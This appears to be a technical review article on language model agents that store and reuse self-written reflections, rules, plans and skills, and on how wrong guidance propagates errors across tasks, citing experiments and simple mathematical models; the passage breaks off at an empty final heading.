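# Language model agents that follow their own written guidance: how wrong plans and rules spread errors across tasks

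## How agents write guidance for themselves and reuse it

A language model agent is a large language model run in a loop. The model takes an action, such as clicking a link or running a command, sees the result, and continues until the task ends. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given input, and they don't change while the agent works, so by default the agent carries nothing from one task to the next. Since 2023 researchers have worked around this by having agents write notes. After a task, the agent writes down what it should do next time. This text is saved in a file or database and is added to the model's input on later tasks. Here, *guidance* means any text or code that steers how an agent does a task, whoever wrote it, though most of the guidance discussed is written by the agent itself.

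Such notes often improve performance, but a wrong stored note can cause errors on later tasks, which is called *error propagation*. For example, an agent that misreads a web page and writes a rule from the misreading can fail every later task in which the rule appears, not just the original one. If the agent then writes new notes from those failed attempts, the error can reappear in the new notes, which is called *error reproduction*.

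### The loop, step by step

Suppose an agent enters suppliers' invoices into an accounting system. The record of each attempt, with its actions, observations and outcome, is a *trajectory*. An automatic test, an error message, a person or, quite often, another call to a language model then judges the outcome. Next, the agent reads the trajectory and writes guidance from it, such as a note that this supplier's dates put the day before the month. The note goes into a *memory store*. When another invoice arrives, *retrieval* picks entries from the store, usually those worded most like the new task, and places them in the model's context, the text it reads before acting. The agent's next attempt produces another trajectory, from which it writes more guidance.

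Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *NLPG*, a method for correcting agents through written instructions, put the loop in one line:

Mₜ₊₁ = Update(Mₜ, {(τᵢ, zᵢ)})

Mₜ is the memory in round t, τᵢ is the trajectory of task i, and zᵢ is the verdict on that trajectory. The agent has no subscript t because its weights and surrounding program don't change between rounds. Everything it learns is stored in M. The formula includes only the verdict on a task, not its true outcome, so the memory can be no more reliable than the source of the verdicts.

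### Four forms of guidance

The systems that introduced the common forms date from 2023 and 2024, and current work still builds on them.

A *reflection* is an agent's note on one attempt at a task. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an actor that does the task, an evaluator that scores the trajectory, and a model that turns the score into advice. The agent then retries the same task with its last few reflections in context, usually one to three. In one example from ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug on a desk that also had a lamp, took the mug, and went to look for a lamp elsewhere. At another desk, which had no lamp, it tried twice to switch one on. Afterwards it wrote, "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug." It also noted which desk held the lamp,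 and its second attempt succeeded.

A *rule* is a general statement drawn from one or more trajectories and applied to other tasks. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gave a model pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task, along with lists of successes from different tasks, and asked it to maintain a shared list of rules. The model could add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new rule started with a count of two and left the list when its count reached zero. One rule from the household tasks advised the agent to think about where people normally use an object, since "a pan is more likely to be found on a stoveburner or countertop" than in a cupboard. At test time, the agent received the full list on every task, together with the stored successes most similar to that task.

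A *parameterised plan* is a sequence of steps with blanks for the details that change between tasks. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a model extract recurring routines from web-browsing trajectories and replace the particulars with named blanks, so that "dry cat food" became {product-name}. Their plan for Amazon's results page has four steps: type {search-term} into the search box, click "Go", click "Sort by", and click {sort-option}. The agent also reused the first steps of a stored plan for finding a place on a map by name in a longer plan for finding the place's zip code. Some plans keep details that should have been blanks. The example for the map site has blanks for the two locations but keeps the numbers of the boxes where the agent typed them, 158 and 163, which can differ on another page. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) classifies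 these plans as "parameterized procedural memory".

A *skill* is a stored, named procedure with a description of what it is for. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs such as craftStoneShovel() and combatZombieWithSword(). The agent revises each program for up to four rounds, using error messages and reports from the game. Once a second copy of the model confirms that the task is done, the agent saves the program in a library, indexed by a numerical encoding of its description. For a new task, the agent retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best and can call them inside longer programs.

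Skills for office and coding work are now commonly stored as folders. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines such a folder as a main document named SKILL.md, which contains the broadly useful procedure, plus any scripts or reference files for rarer cases. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes official skills of this kind for spreadsheets, PDF files, Word documents and slides. People wrote those skills, but an agent that can edit files can also write or revise such a folder, as agents did in *Trace2Skill*.

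Some systems keep all their lessons in one document, a playbook, and revise it after each task. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) introduced a memory of strategies and code snippets that the model curates from its own outputs, without access to correct answers. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a playbook can lose most of its content when a model rewrites the whole document each time. In one run, it shrank in a single step from 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no playbook. Their system, ACE, instead divides the playbook into numbered items, each with a tally of how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. One model performs the task, another extracts lessons, and a third drafts new items, which ordinary code merges into the list. *Consolidation*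 means rewriting several trajectories or older notes into a shorter, more general entry. Every system that goes beyond single-task reflection does this in some form.

In all these designs, the stored text remains advice. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) notes that in Reflexion, ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory and Voyager, a language model receives the retrieved text and still decides each step. The agent can therefore ignore guidance, whether good or bad. When Agent Workflow Memory offered its plans as ready-made functions, the agent called them in only 18.5% of tasks.

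### Why agents do this

Changing a model's weights takes data and computing power, and users of closed models cannot do it freely. Written guidance needs neither and works with any model that accepts text. A person can also inspect, correct or delete a rule.

The gains can be large. Ni and colleagues had an agent built on the model Qwen3.5-122B answer 50 questions about scanned forms, invoices and letters. Copies of the same model then proposed edits to a skill, one trajectory at a time, and merged them, favouring edits that recurred. On 5,299 *held-out* questions, which were not used to write the skill, accuracy rose from 70.27% to 92.52%. No stronger model was used as a teacher, but the copies that analysed failed attempts could compare them with the correct answers, which an agent at work often lacks. Liu and colleagues also report an average gain of 8.71 points across six benchmarks,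 measured against the strongest competing method on each.

In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) had nine models write themselves advice, explanations or instructions after answering multiple-choice questions incorrectly. Every type of note raised scores. However, the models saw the correct answers while writing the notes, and the researchers redacted those answers afterwards. The models also retried only the questions they had got wrong, which cannot lower a score, so the study could not have detected harm.

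Even guidance written by experts can lower an agent's performance. In tests by Ni and colleagues, Anthropic's spreadsheet skill raised the larger Qwen model's score on a set of spreadsheet tasks from 27.67% to 48.33% but lowered a smaller Qwen model's score from 19.00% to 9.67%. When guidance from other tasks lowers performance below the no-guidance level, this is called *negative transfer*.

Researchers measure such effects mostly in a few shared test environments:

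- **ALFWorld** is the text-only household from the mug example, where the agent finds, moves, cleans, heats or cools objects. The usual test set has 134 tasks of six kinds.
- **ScienceWorld** simulates school science experiments in text, such as boiling a liquid or testing whether a material conducts electricity.
- **WebShop** is a simulated online shop in which the agent must buy a product that fits a customer's request, with partial credit for a near match.
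- **AppWorld** offers simulated everyday apps, email and file storage among them, which the agent operates by writing code.
- **ARC-AGI** consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver infers a transformation from a few examples and applies it to a new grid.
- **SWE-bench** takes real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the code, and the project's own tests decide whether the edit works.
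- **Terminal-Bench** sets tasks that the agent carries out by typing commands, such as building software or configuring a server, and automatic tests check the result.

### Where an error can enter

Errors can enter when an agent judges whether its own attempt succeeded. On programming problems, Reflexion agents wrote their own tests and treated any program that passed them as correct. Programs that passed all their tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and 1.4% of the time on HumanEval, a similar set. Reflexion scored higher than plain GPT-4 on HumanEval (91.0% to 80.1%) but lower on MBPP (77.1% to 80.1%). Voyager's checker sometimes made the opposite mistake and rejected a success, for instance when it failed to recognise that spider string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider. Rejecting a success delays storing a good skill, but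 accepting a failure is worse for a memory store because it saves a faulty procedure as proven. Agent Workflow Memory also relies on a language model's judgment for its *admission gate*, the check an entry must pass before the agent stores it. The paper acknowledges that some accepted trajectories were wrong and produced incorrect plans, which lowered performance.

An agent can misdiagnose a failure even when the verdict that it failed is correct. The agent with the mug blamed the order of its search, but it failed because it walked away from the lamp, which stood beside the mug. On the second attempt it again picked up the mug first, and it succeeded because it stayed at the desk with the lamp. The faulty explanation did no damage on that one task. However, a rule for other rooms would leave out the desk's number and keep the faulty explanation. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this problem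 when they used reflections to help write rules. Success on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia, dropped from 39% to 29%, barely above the 28% of an agent with no experience. They suspect that invented details in the reflections misled the rule-writer.

A correct lesson can also lose its conditions when a model writes it into the store. The *scope* of a piece of guidance is the set of situations in which it is warranted, and *overgeneralisation* means stating it, or acting on it, beyond that set. Researchers' instructions to the rule-writing model encourage this. ExpeL's prompt forbids mentioning the original attempts, on the grounds that all rules "should be GENERALLY APPLICABLE", and Voyager's specifies that code should be "generic and reusable". A model that follows such instructions will tend to cut conditions such as "on this supplier's invoices". Zhang, Lin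 and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, identify this loss of conditions as one of three mechanisms behind the decline they measured in agents' memories.

Retrieval can then deliver the entry to a task it does not fit. A system that compares wording may match two invoices that are worded almost identically but follow different date conventions. The choice of entry has a large effect on success. In ALFWorld, ExpeL agents succeeded on 59% of tasks when given the most similar past successes and 42.5% when given random ones. If an agent reads its full list of rules each time, as ExpeL's does, a bad rule reaches every task.

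Wang and colleagues observed that agents with stored web plans had difficulty recognizing when to depart from them. For example, a flight-booking plan that enters "New York" and goes straight to the next step fails when the site shows a list of nearby airports to choose from. Prompts can make this worse. When Zhao and colleagues transferred rules from one kind of task to another, they told the agent in the prompt that following the rules closely was "MANDATORY".

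### One wrong rule against scattered slips

If the invented invoice agent from earlier has no faulty guidance and makes random mistakes on 2% of 200 invoices, it fails on 4. Those failures are unrelated, such as a mistyped total on one invoice and a missed page on another.

Suppose the agent's note about one supplier has become a rule that all invoices put the day before the month. The agent retrieves the rule for 40% of its 200 invoices, or 80, and follows it on 70% of those, or 56. In 80% of these cases the supplier writes the month first, so the agent records the wrong date. The result is 200 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 44.8, or about 45 failures of the same kind. None of the three percentages is extreme, but the total is high because the agent retrieves the same rule for 80 invoices.

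A common way to make agents more reliable is to run each task several times and take the majority answer. This works very well against random errors. If each run fails independently with a probability of 2%, at least two runs out of three fail only 0.12% of the time, and the expected number of failures drops from 4 to about 0.25. Voting doesn't reliably remove errors caused by the rule, because the agent reads the same rule in every run. If some feature of the invoice determines whether the agent follows the rule, all three runs give the same wrong date and the 45 failures remain. If the agent instead follows the rule at random, 70% of the time, voting increases the number of failures because it favors the answer that is already more likely. On each of the 64 invoices where the rule is both present and wrong, the majority answer is wrong with a probability of 78%, which gives about 50 failures.

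Repeating a failed run helps only if something outside the agent can recognise a wrong date and the agent sometimes ignores its rule. With three tries per invoice and a perfect check, about 22 of the 45 failures would remain in the random case, and all 45 would remain in the other case. Repetition also gives little warning of the problem, because an agent with a bad rule may produce very similar scores from one run to the next, which looks like reliability.

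This multiplication also explains the appeal of writing rules, since one correct rule can prevent 45 failures. If somebody finds the wrong rule, deleting it repairs all 45 failures at once. But the calculation assumes that the memory store doesn't change while the agent works through the invoices. A working agent would write new notes from the 45 misdated entries as it went, and some of those notes could contain the same mistake.

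## What mathematical models of the loop predict

When an agent writes new notes from its own failed attempts, a mistake in its store of notes can fade or spread, depending on how often the agent reads a wrong note and how often it then writes another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, built a small mathematical model of this and tested it on real language models. The mathematical model has no attacker. The store starts with some false records, and the agent writes all the later ones itself.

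Their agent has a simpler job than entering invoices. Its store holds short records that all answer one question, such as what a company's revenue was in a given quarter. Some records give the right figure, and others have one digit changed. At each step the agent reads a few records chosen at random, answers the question, and adds its answer to the store as a new record. The company is invented, so a model could not have learned the figure in training. The prompt includes no warning that records may be wrong, and the agent gets no feedback on whether its answer was right.

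### When a wrong record spreads

Let n be the number of records in the store, f the share that are false, and k the number the agent reads per step. The model represents the agent's behaviour with a *copy function*, γ(j/k), which is the probability that the agent writes a false record after reading k records of which j are false.

Each step adds one record. The false share rises on average if the chance that this new record is false is higher than f, and falls if it is lower:

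expected change in f ≈ (chance that the new record is false − f) / n

When f is small, nearly every read contains either no false records or exactly one. Each of the k records has a chance f of being false, so the chance of reading one is about k × f. If the agent writes a false record only after reading one, then

chance that the new record is false ≈ k × f × γ(1/k)

This is larger than f, so the false share grows, when γ(1/k) > 1/k. The share shrinks when γ(1/k) < 1/k. Because f cancels out, the threshold is the same whether 2% or 0.2% of the records are false.

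Suppose the agent reads five records at a time and 2% of the records in its store are false. About 10% of reads contain a false record (9.2% contain exactly one and 0.4% contain two or more). If the agent copies a lone false record 30% of the time, about 3% of new records are false, which is more than 2%, so the false share of the store grows. If it copies one 10% of the time, about 1% of new records are false and the share declines. When the agent reads five records at a time, the threshold copying rate is 20%.

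Reading more records lowers the threshold, to 12.5% at k = 8, because the agent reads each false record more often. This doesn't necessarily spread more errors, though, because the copy probability will usually fall too. A lone false record is easier to reject among seven true ones than among four.

The false share grows slowly near the threshold. In a store of 1,000 records with 20 false ones, the next 100 records would include 3 false ones at the higher copy rate, which raises the share from 2.00% to 2.09%. Solving the equation for small f shows that the store has to quadruple before the false share doubles. At the lower copy rate, quadrupling the store halves the share, but the number of false records still doubles, from 20 in 1,000 to 40 in 4,000, so the agent can keep making an error even as the false share falls.

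### The ceiling when nothing is deleted

If a store never deletes records, the true ones it started with remain, so the share of false records can't reach 100%. Chen and colleagues started many runs with ten records, nine of them false, and let the agent write 150 more. If all 150 are false, 159 of the store's 160 records will be false, or 99.4%.

Adding R verified records (records known to be true) lowers this ceiling to 159/(160 + R). With R = 40 it is 159/200, or about 80%. The ceiling is a worst case and does not show how many runs will come near it, but it affects how to interpret results. With 148 verified records the ceiling is 51.6%, so a test that counts runs ending more than half false will find almost none, however badly the agent behaves. Chen and colleagues had to discard the result of one of their own tests for this reason.

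Because some true records survive, a mostly false store also still holds the right answer. When 90% of a large store is false, a random read of eight records includes at least one true record 57% of the time. On stores built to be 90% false, Gemma 3 27B (an open model from Google) answered 18.8% of questions correctly when asked once. When asked eight times, with a fresh read each time, it gave the right answer at least once on 62.5% of questions. Repetition can help here, unlike with the invoice agent's rule, because each attempt draws different records.

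### Two outcomes, and an average that describes neither

The main test ran five open models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on 44 invented topics each, for a total of 220 runs. Each run started with nine out of ten records false, and the model read eight records at a time. By the end, about 31% or less of the stored records were false in 39 runs, about 51% or more were false in 173, and only 8 runs fell in between. The lower group averaged 16% false records and the upper group 95%.

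Across all 220 runs, the stores ended up 79% false on average, but only 18 runs finished within ten points of that figure. Most stores were almost entirely false, and a minority had largely recovered.

The measured copy rates help explain the split. The table shows the percentage of answers that were false, by the number of false records in the preceding read. It omits cells with fewer than 30 reads.

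| Model | 1 of 8 false | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 5% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 6% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% | 13% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% |
| Ministral 8B | 3% | 4% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | – | – | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% |

Gemma almost always rejects the false figure until that figure has a seven-to-one majority, and then nearly always copies it. A store gains more true records if it drifts towards mostly true ones, and more false records if it stays mostly false. To check that this feedback was why few runs with real models ended between 35% and 50% false, Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a script that wrote a false record 30% of the time whatever it read. With the script, 113 of 300 runs ended in that range.

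The threshold argument also implies that a single true record in a store gets diluted unless the agent sides with it more than 1/k of the time, which is 12.5% here. After reading seven false records and one true one, three models fell below that threshold: Gemma gave the true answer 7% of the time, Phi-4 9% and Qwen3 10%. Granite and Ministral were barely above it, at 14%.

For a store that is 90% false, the averaged equation predicts that the share of false records will fall for four of the five models, yet between 68% and 82% of those models' runs ended mostly false. This is partly because the equation treats the eight reads as independent draws, which for Gemma gives about an 80% chance that the next record is false. But an agent that reads eight different records from a store of ten, nine of them false, always sees at least seven false ones. With Gemma's measured rates, the actual chance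 is about 94%.

Chance and topic also matter. In two of Gemma's runs, seven of the eight records in the first read were false. In one run Gemma first wrote the true figure, went on to write it 148 times out of 150, and finished at 7% false. In the other it first wrote the false figure and finished at 99.4% false. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the starting store eightfold, the spread between runs shrank by a factor of only 1.07, where independent luck would give 2.83, so luck in a small store does not seem to explain the difference. The two runs also used different invented figures, which may have mattered more. In another set of runs on nine topics, all five models ended contaminated on the same four topics and clean on the other five. Chen and colleagues do not have a full explanation for this split.

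The copy function accounts for most of the model's effect on the outcome. When a script wrote false records at the rates measured for Gemma, the records ended up mostly false in 61% of simulated runs, compared with 68% for Gemma itself. With rates measured on only three topics, the same script predicted 8.5%. The copy function therefore needs to be measured on many topics if it is to be used as a warning sign.

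Larger models did no better. All 20 Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs ended mostly false, as did 14 of 20 GPT-4o runs. Both models are well behind the current frontier, and Chen and colleagues report no runs with newer systems.

### How well the threshold predicts

Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on real facts. They took 36 places and their capitals from Wikidata, a public database, and used another real capital as the false answer. Each store started with one false record in ten. In 353 of 360 runs, the share of false records rose when the copy rate was above 1/8 and fell when it was below.

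This result is weak evidence that the threshold can forecast a run's direction, because the copy rate was measured in the same run it was meant to predict. Most runs also went the same way. Only about 19 of the 360 ended mostly false, so always predicting that the share would fall could have been right up to 341 times. The threshold was right only slightly more often.

Gemma's results on invented topics are harder to explain. In the table, Gemma copies a lone false record 3% of the time, far below the threshold of 12.5%. Yet when Chen and colleagues started Gemma with one false record in ten, 10 of 20 runs ended mostly false. The 3% probably understates the copy rate on some topics because it was measured in runs that started 90% false. In those runs, reads with a single false record occur only after the run has mostly recovered, so the figure overrepresents topics on which Gemma favours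 the truth. On other topics the copy rate could be well above the threshold, and an average would hide it. For a working agent, a low overall copy rate is therefore weak reassurance about any particular kind of task.

The copy rate also depends on what the model already knows. When every record it read was false, the agent repeated the false capital 71% of the time for the places it knew least about and 41% of the time for those it knew best. In the same experiment, it repeated the false information about invented topics every time. Tests on invented topics therefore overstate how often an agent would copy records about facts the model learned in training. But they may better represent the things agents most need notes about, such as one supplier's date format, which no model has seen in training.

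### Verified records work better early

Adding a verified record lowers the share of false records much more in a small store than in a large one. Adding 15 verified records to the original ten cuts the false share from 90% (9 of 10) to 36% (9 of 25). Adding the same 15 after the agent has written 150 false records cuts it only from 99.4% (159 of 160) to 91% (159 of 175). Verified records added early also change what the agent reads next, and therefore what it writes.

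Chen and colleagues tested this by inserting 15 true records at the start of a run, evenly through it, or at the end. The share of runs that ended mostly false was 20% with early records, 33% with evenly spaced ones and 40% with late ones, compared with 47% when they added none. Each figure covers only 15 runs, so the difference between late records and none is a single run. With 45 records, the shares were 7% for early, 20% for even and 47% for late, the last being the same as with no added records.

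A larger repeat with 220 runs per schedule produced the same order. With 45 verified records, the stores ended on average at 59% of their ceiling when the records came early, 67% when they were spread out and 77% when they came late. The order was the same with 75 and 120 records. The three schedules would be equivalent under a rule that only sets what fraction of the store someone must check. A person who can review only a few dozen of an agent's notes would do best to review the first few dozen.

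The same paper also tests an admission gate and labels that show where each record came from, which belong with the other remedies.

### What similarity-based retrieval changes

All of this assumes that the agent reads records at random. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models and ten topics using a standard text-similarity ranking, which is closer to how most agents retrieve records.

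Ranking records by similarity, instead of reading them at random, pushed each store towards whichever extreme it was already near. When one record in ten was false at the start, 53% of runs ended with mostly false records under random reading, compared with at most 3% under ranking. When nine in ten were false at the start, 93% of runs ended that way under random reading and 100% under ranking.

This happened because the similarity ranking kept returning the same records. In a check before the main runs, it returned the same eight records on all 59 steps, while random reading never returned the same set twice in a row. An agent that keeps reading the same eight records tends to keep giving the same answer, and the new records it writes have little effect because it rarely reads them. Similarity also could not help the agent find the true answer, because the search compares records with the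 question, and the true and false records differ only in one digit of the answer. Two other ranking methods, both based on matching words or letters, had the same problem.

The 1/k threshold doesn't apply to this kind of retrieval, where it matters more which entries rank first. If an agent's store is mostly correct, a stray false entry may never be retrieved. But if the wrong rule about dates is the entry worded most like an invoice task, the agent will read it on every such task, and a hundred correct notes ranked lower will not offset it.

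### Stores that overwrite old entries

Many memory systems replace entries instead of only adding them. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a store with four slots per task, which hold the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the latest failure, and an earlier failure that has proved useful. A new trajectory either takes over a slot or is not kept as a separate entry.

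Their error model follows a single slot. At each update a clean slot turns bad with probability a, and a bad slot turns clean with probability b. (In the paper these are γ and λ, but that γ is not the copy function.) Let p be the long-run share of bad slots. In a steady state, as many slots turn bad as turn clean:

a × (1 − p) = b × p, so p = a / (a + b)

If 2% of clean slots turn bad at each update and 18% of bad ones turn clean, the store settles at 2/(2 + 18), or 10% bad. A bad entry lasts about 5.6 updates on average (1/0.18). The starting point has no lasting effect, so a store that begins 90% bad also settles at 10%. In the store that never deletes, by contrast, the early records can determine the outcome of the whole run.

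The steady level depends on a and b being constant. That is reasonable if errors come from outside, such as from a noisy test. If the agent copies errors from its own store, a should rise as the share of false records grows. Suppose each new record overwrites a randomly chosen old one. The old record is false with probability f, so the false share still grows whenever the new record is false with probability greater than f. This is the same condition as before, with a threshold of 1/k when errors are rare. Overwriting protects a store when it removes false records more often than true ones, which requires some signal about which records are false.

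That signal is hard to get. Yang and colleagues define a bad entry as one that doesn't help but gets credit because it was in the agent's context when the agent succeeded. They did not estimate a or b, which would require running the same task with and without each entry. In a stress test on tasks that use operating-system commands, they blanked the useful content of 10% of the first round's entries but kept the titles. After ten rounds, blank entries made up 0.15% of the overwriting store and 1.02% of a store that kept growing. Success in the last round was 82.0% with the overwriting store and 79.2% with the growing one.

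Dilution explains some of the fall from 10% in the growing store. But Yang and colleagues also observed the loop there. When an agent retrieved a blank entry, it wrote another entry with the same blank. Blank entries are less harmful than wrong rules because they give the agent nothing to act on.

### From facts to rules

A false revenue figure is wrong in every task, and the agent reproduces it by repeating it. A rule is harder to model because it may be right for one task and wrong for another, and the agent has to act on it before writing a new one. Acting on a rule may also expose a mistake in it. An accounting system might reject a date with a thirteenth month, for example, whereas the agent in Chen and colleagues' loop never receives evidence that it is wrong. Their copy rates therefore can't be used as estimates for rules, and a mistaken rule could spread more or less easily than a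 false figure.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, give a model for rules that covers a single step. They flag stored rules that are associated with lower success on later tasks. They then multiply three probabilities:

- q is the chance that the trajectories used to write a new rule include one made with a flagged rule in context.
- α is the chance that the new rule is itself flagged, given that exposure.
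- η is the chance that the system stores it, given both.

If q is 0.3, α is 0.4 and η is 0.5, then 6% of attempts to write a rule store a new flagged rule with another flagged rule in its history. A remedy can lower any of the three. For instance, keeping exposed trajectories out of rule-writing lowers q, and rejecting bad rules before they are stored lowers η.

Wang and colleagues stress that α is not a growth factor. The agent might write flagged rules just as often from trajectories with no such history, in which case the old rule did no extra harm. Even if exposure does raise the rate, the 6% doesn't show whether flagged rules become more common. That also depends on how many new rules each flagged rule leads to while it remains in the store, and on how fast correct rules accumulate beside it. In the model for facts, k × γ(1/k) combines these quantities into one number, but nobody has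 yet measured the equivalent for rules.

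## What run logs show about wrong reflections

An agent running on Reflexion writes itself a note, or reflection, before retrying a task, and its logs keep all of these notes. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) searched public Reflexion logs from an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for wrong reflections that the agent kept repeating. The agent produced these errors itself while trying to explain its failures, whereas Chen and colleagues planted the first false records in their experiments.

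### Counting repeated notes

Dixit and colleagues measure repetition with the *Reflection Repetition Rate*, or RRR. For each task, it is the share of reflections after the first that closely match any earlier one:

RRR = (later reflections that match an earlier one) / (number of reflections − 1)

Two reflections match if a standard text comparison gives them a similarity of at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reflections of 100 characters each would need to have about 85 characters in common, in the same order.

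Suppose the invoice agent fails on one invoice five times and writes a note after each failure. In the first note, it blames the supplier's name, and in the second, it writes the same thing with one word changed. It blames the currency in the third note, repeats the third in the fourth, and repeats the first in the fifth. Three of the last four notes match an earlier one, so the RRR is 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call a task's memory "frozen" when the rate is 0.5 or higher.

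The RRR measures only wording, so it can be high for an agent that repeats a correct note and zero for one that rewords the same mistake each time. One HumanEval problem asks for a program that finds where a polynomial equals zero. The agent's nine reflections on it all gave the same diagnosis, that the code failed to update two bounds, and none identified an input that made the code fail. The RRR for that problem was only 0.50, so it missed half of the repeats.

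### Notes about the wrong object

The logs cover 134 ALFWorld tasks, with up to 15 attempts at each. The agent needed at least one reflection on 50 of them, and 16 of those 50 had frozen memory. Dixit and colleagues found that none of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. It wrote 14 reflections, all about a tomato and a microwave, although ALFWorld restates the task at the start of every attempt. In some other tasks, the agent kept the right destination but replaced the object.

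A count of exactly zero is somewhat suspicious. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of the folder that holds each task's file, and they don't report checking it against the task sentence in the log. The finding may well be real, but mismatched folders and logs would also make the notes appear to concern a different task.

Tasks with frozen memory took 7.6 trials on average to solve, compared with 1.5 for the others, and the rank correlation between RRR and the number of trials was 0.81. Some of this association would exist even if repetition did no harm. A task solved after one reflection has no later reflection that could be a repeat, and each further failure adds one that might match an earlier one, so slow tasks tend to have a higher RRR.

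### Whether the notes caused the failures

To test whether the 16 tasks were simply hard, Dixit and colleagues ran them again with GPT-3.5-turbo and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent now solved two tasks, both about examining an object under a lamp, in one trial instead of seven and eight. It still had not solved the other 14 after ten trials. They conclude that the notes did harm in two tasks and that the agent lacked the ability to do the rest. On their reading, most of the repetition accompanied failure without causing it.

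Even the two successes are doubtful evidence of harm from the notes. A Reflexion agent writes its first note after failing, so it has none on its first attempt. If "1 trial" means the first attempt, the original agent had already failed the task under the same conditions, and wiping the memory cannot explain the difference. The second agent may have been lucky, or the model may have changed under the same name since the original logs. Dixit and colleagues didn't rerun the tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo's notes left in place, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

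The paper's main table raises a different doubt about the other 14. It lists how many trials the original agent took on each task and reports that it solved 0 of 16. But 12 of the 16 numbers are below ten, and Dixit and colleagues treat two of those, the seven and the eight, as solved tasks. The numbers add up to 121, so they may be counts of reflections rather than trials. Even then, an agent that has 15 attempts but stops writing notes after six has presumably solved the task. If so, the agent with the wrong notes solved ten tasks that the agent without notes could not solve in ten attempts. Either the notes helped or something else about the rerun made the tasks harder, and the published figures don't show which.

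### Whether pass/fail feedback is to blame

Dixit and colleagues attribute wrong reflections to the feedback agents receive. When an ALFWorld attempt fails after 40 steps, the agent learns that it failed but not which step was wrong, so it has to guess and then stores the guess as a lesson. In WebShop, 121 of 218 reflections from frozen tasks only restated the symptom, such as having clicked the wrong item, without identifying which size, colour or price requirement the item didn't meet. A failed unit test (a small automatic check of a program) is much more informative because it shows which input produced the wrong result.

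In support, they report frozen memory on 82% of WebShop tasks and 32% of ALFWorld tasks, which give pass/fail feedback, but on only 17% of HumanEval problems, which come with unit tests. This evidence is weak because WebShop and ALFWorld differ by 50 percentage points despite having the same kind of feedback, while ALFWorld and HumanEval, which have different kinds, differ by only 15. The HumanEval figure is also based on just 4 of 23 problems.

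The table's HotpotQA row has to be set aside. It lists 46% of questions as frozen, with an average RRR of 0.059, but frozen questions have an RRR of at least 0.5, so the average should be at least 0.23. In the text, the same figures mean that the agent never answered 46% of the questions correctly and that it corrected 5.9% of its wrong answers from one attempt to the next. The text then compares that 5.9% with "64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop", which are repetition rates.

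A better test gives different feedback on the same problems. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with newer models, giving them five attempts at each programming problem. In one condition, the attempts were independent. In another, the model saw its earlier attempts and learned only that they had failed. In a third, it also saw details of the failed tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, averaged over three runs of 40 problems.

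| Model | Independent attempts | Pass/fail only | Test details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

Test details helped every model, while the verdict alone helped Sonnet a lot but did little or nothing for DeepSeek and Qwen. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out why its code failed, so how much feedback an agent needs depends on the model. The test details also reveal part of what the grader checks, so some of the gain comes from knowing more about the required answer.

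In their second experiment, which is closer to reflection, five models answered questions and a grader marked the answers against a list of requirements. Yen and colleagues measured the share of initially missed requirements that the models met in a later attempt. That share was 36.5% with independent attempts, 34.4% when the models were told only the verdict, and 36.8% when they received critiques from a language model that had not seen the requirements. It was 73.8% when the critic had seen them. A critic without the requirements is in much the same position as an agent that reflects knowing only that it failed, and on average its advice helped no more than starting again. Yen and colleagues tested only retries of the same task, so they didn't measure how such advice would affect other tasks.

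A model can fail to correct its code even when the feedback is good. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same code in 48% of its revisions. On one problem, the failed test showed the function name that the code needed, but Qwen described the mismatch as "a copy-paste error in the main problem header" and kept the old name.

Some of this repetition may be copying. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports tests of six small models that call software tools. All six became more likely to write a failed call again once the call and its error message were in the transcript. Their most likely output repeated the call word for word on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, and it persisted when a neutral response replaced the error. A Reflexion agent also has its earlier reflections in context, so when it writes nearly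 the same reflection several times, it may be partly copying them as well as repeating the same wrong diagnosis.

### What changes with newer models

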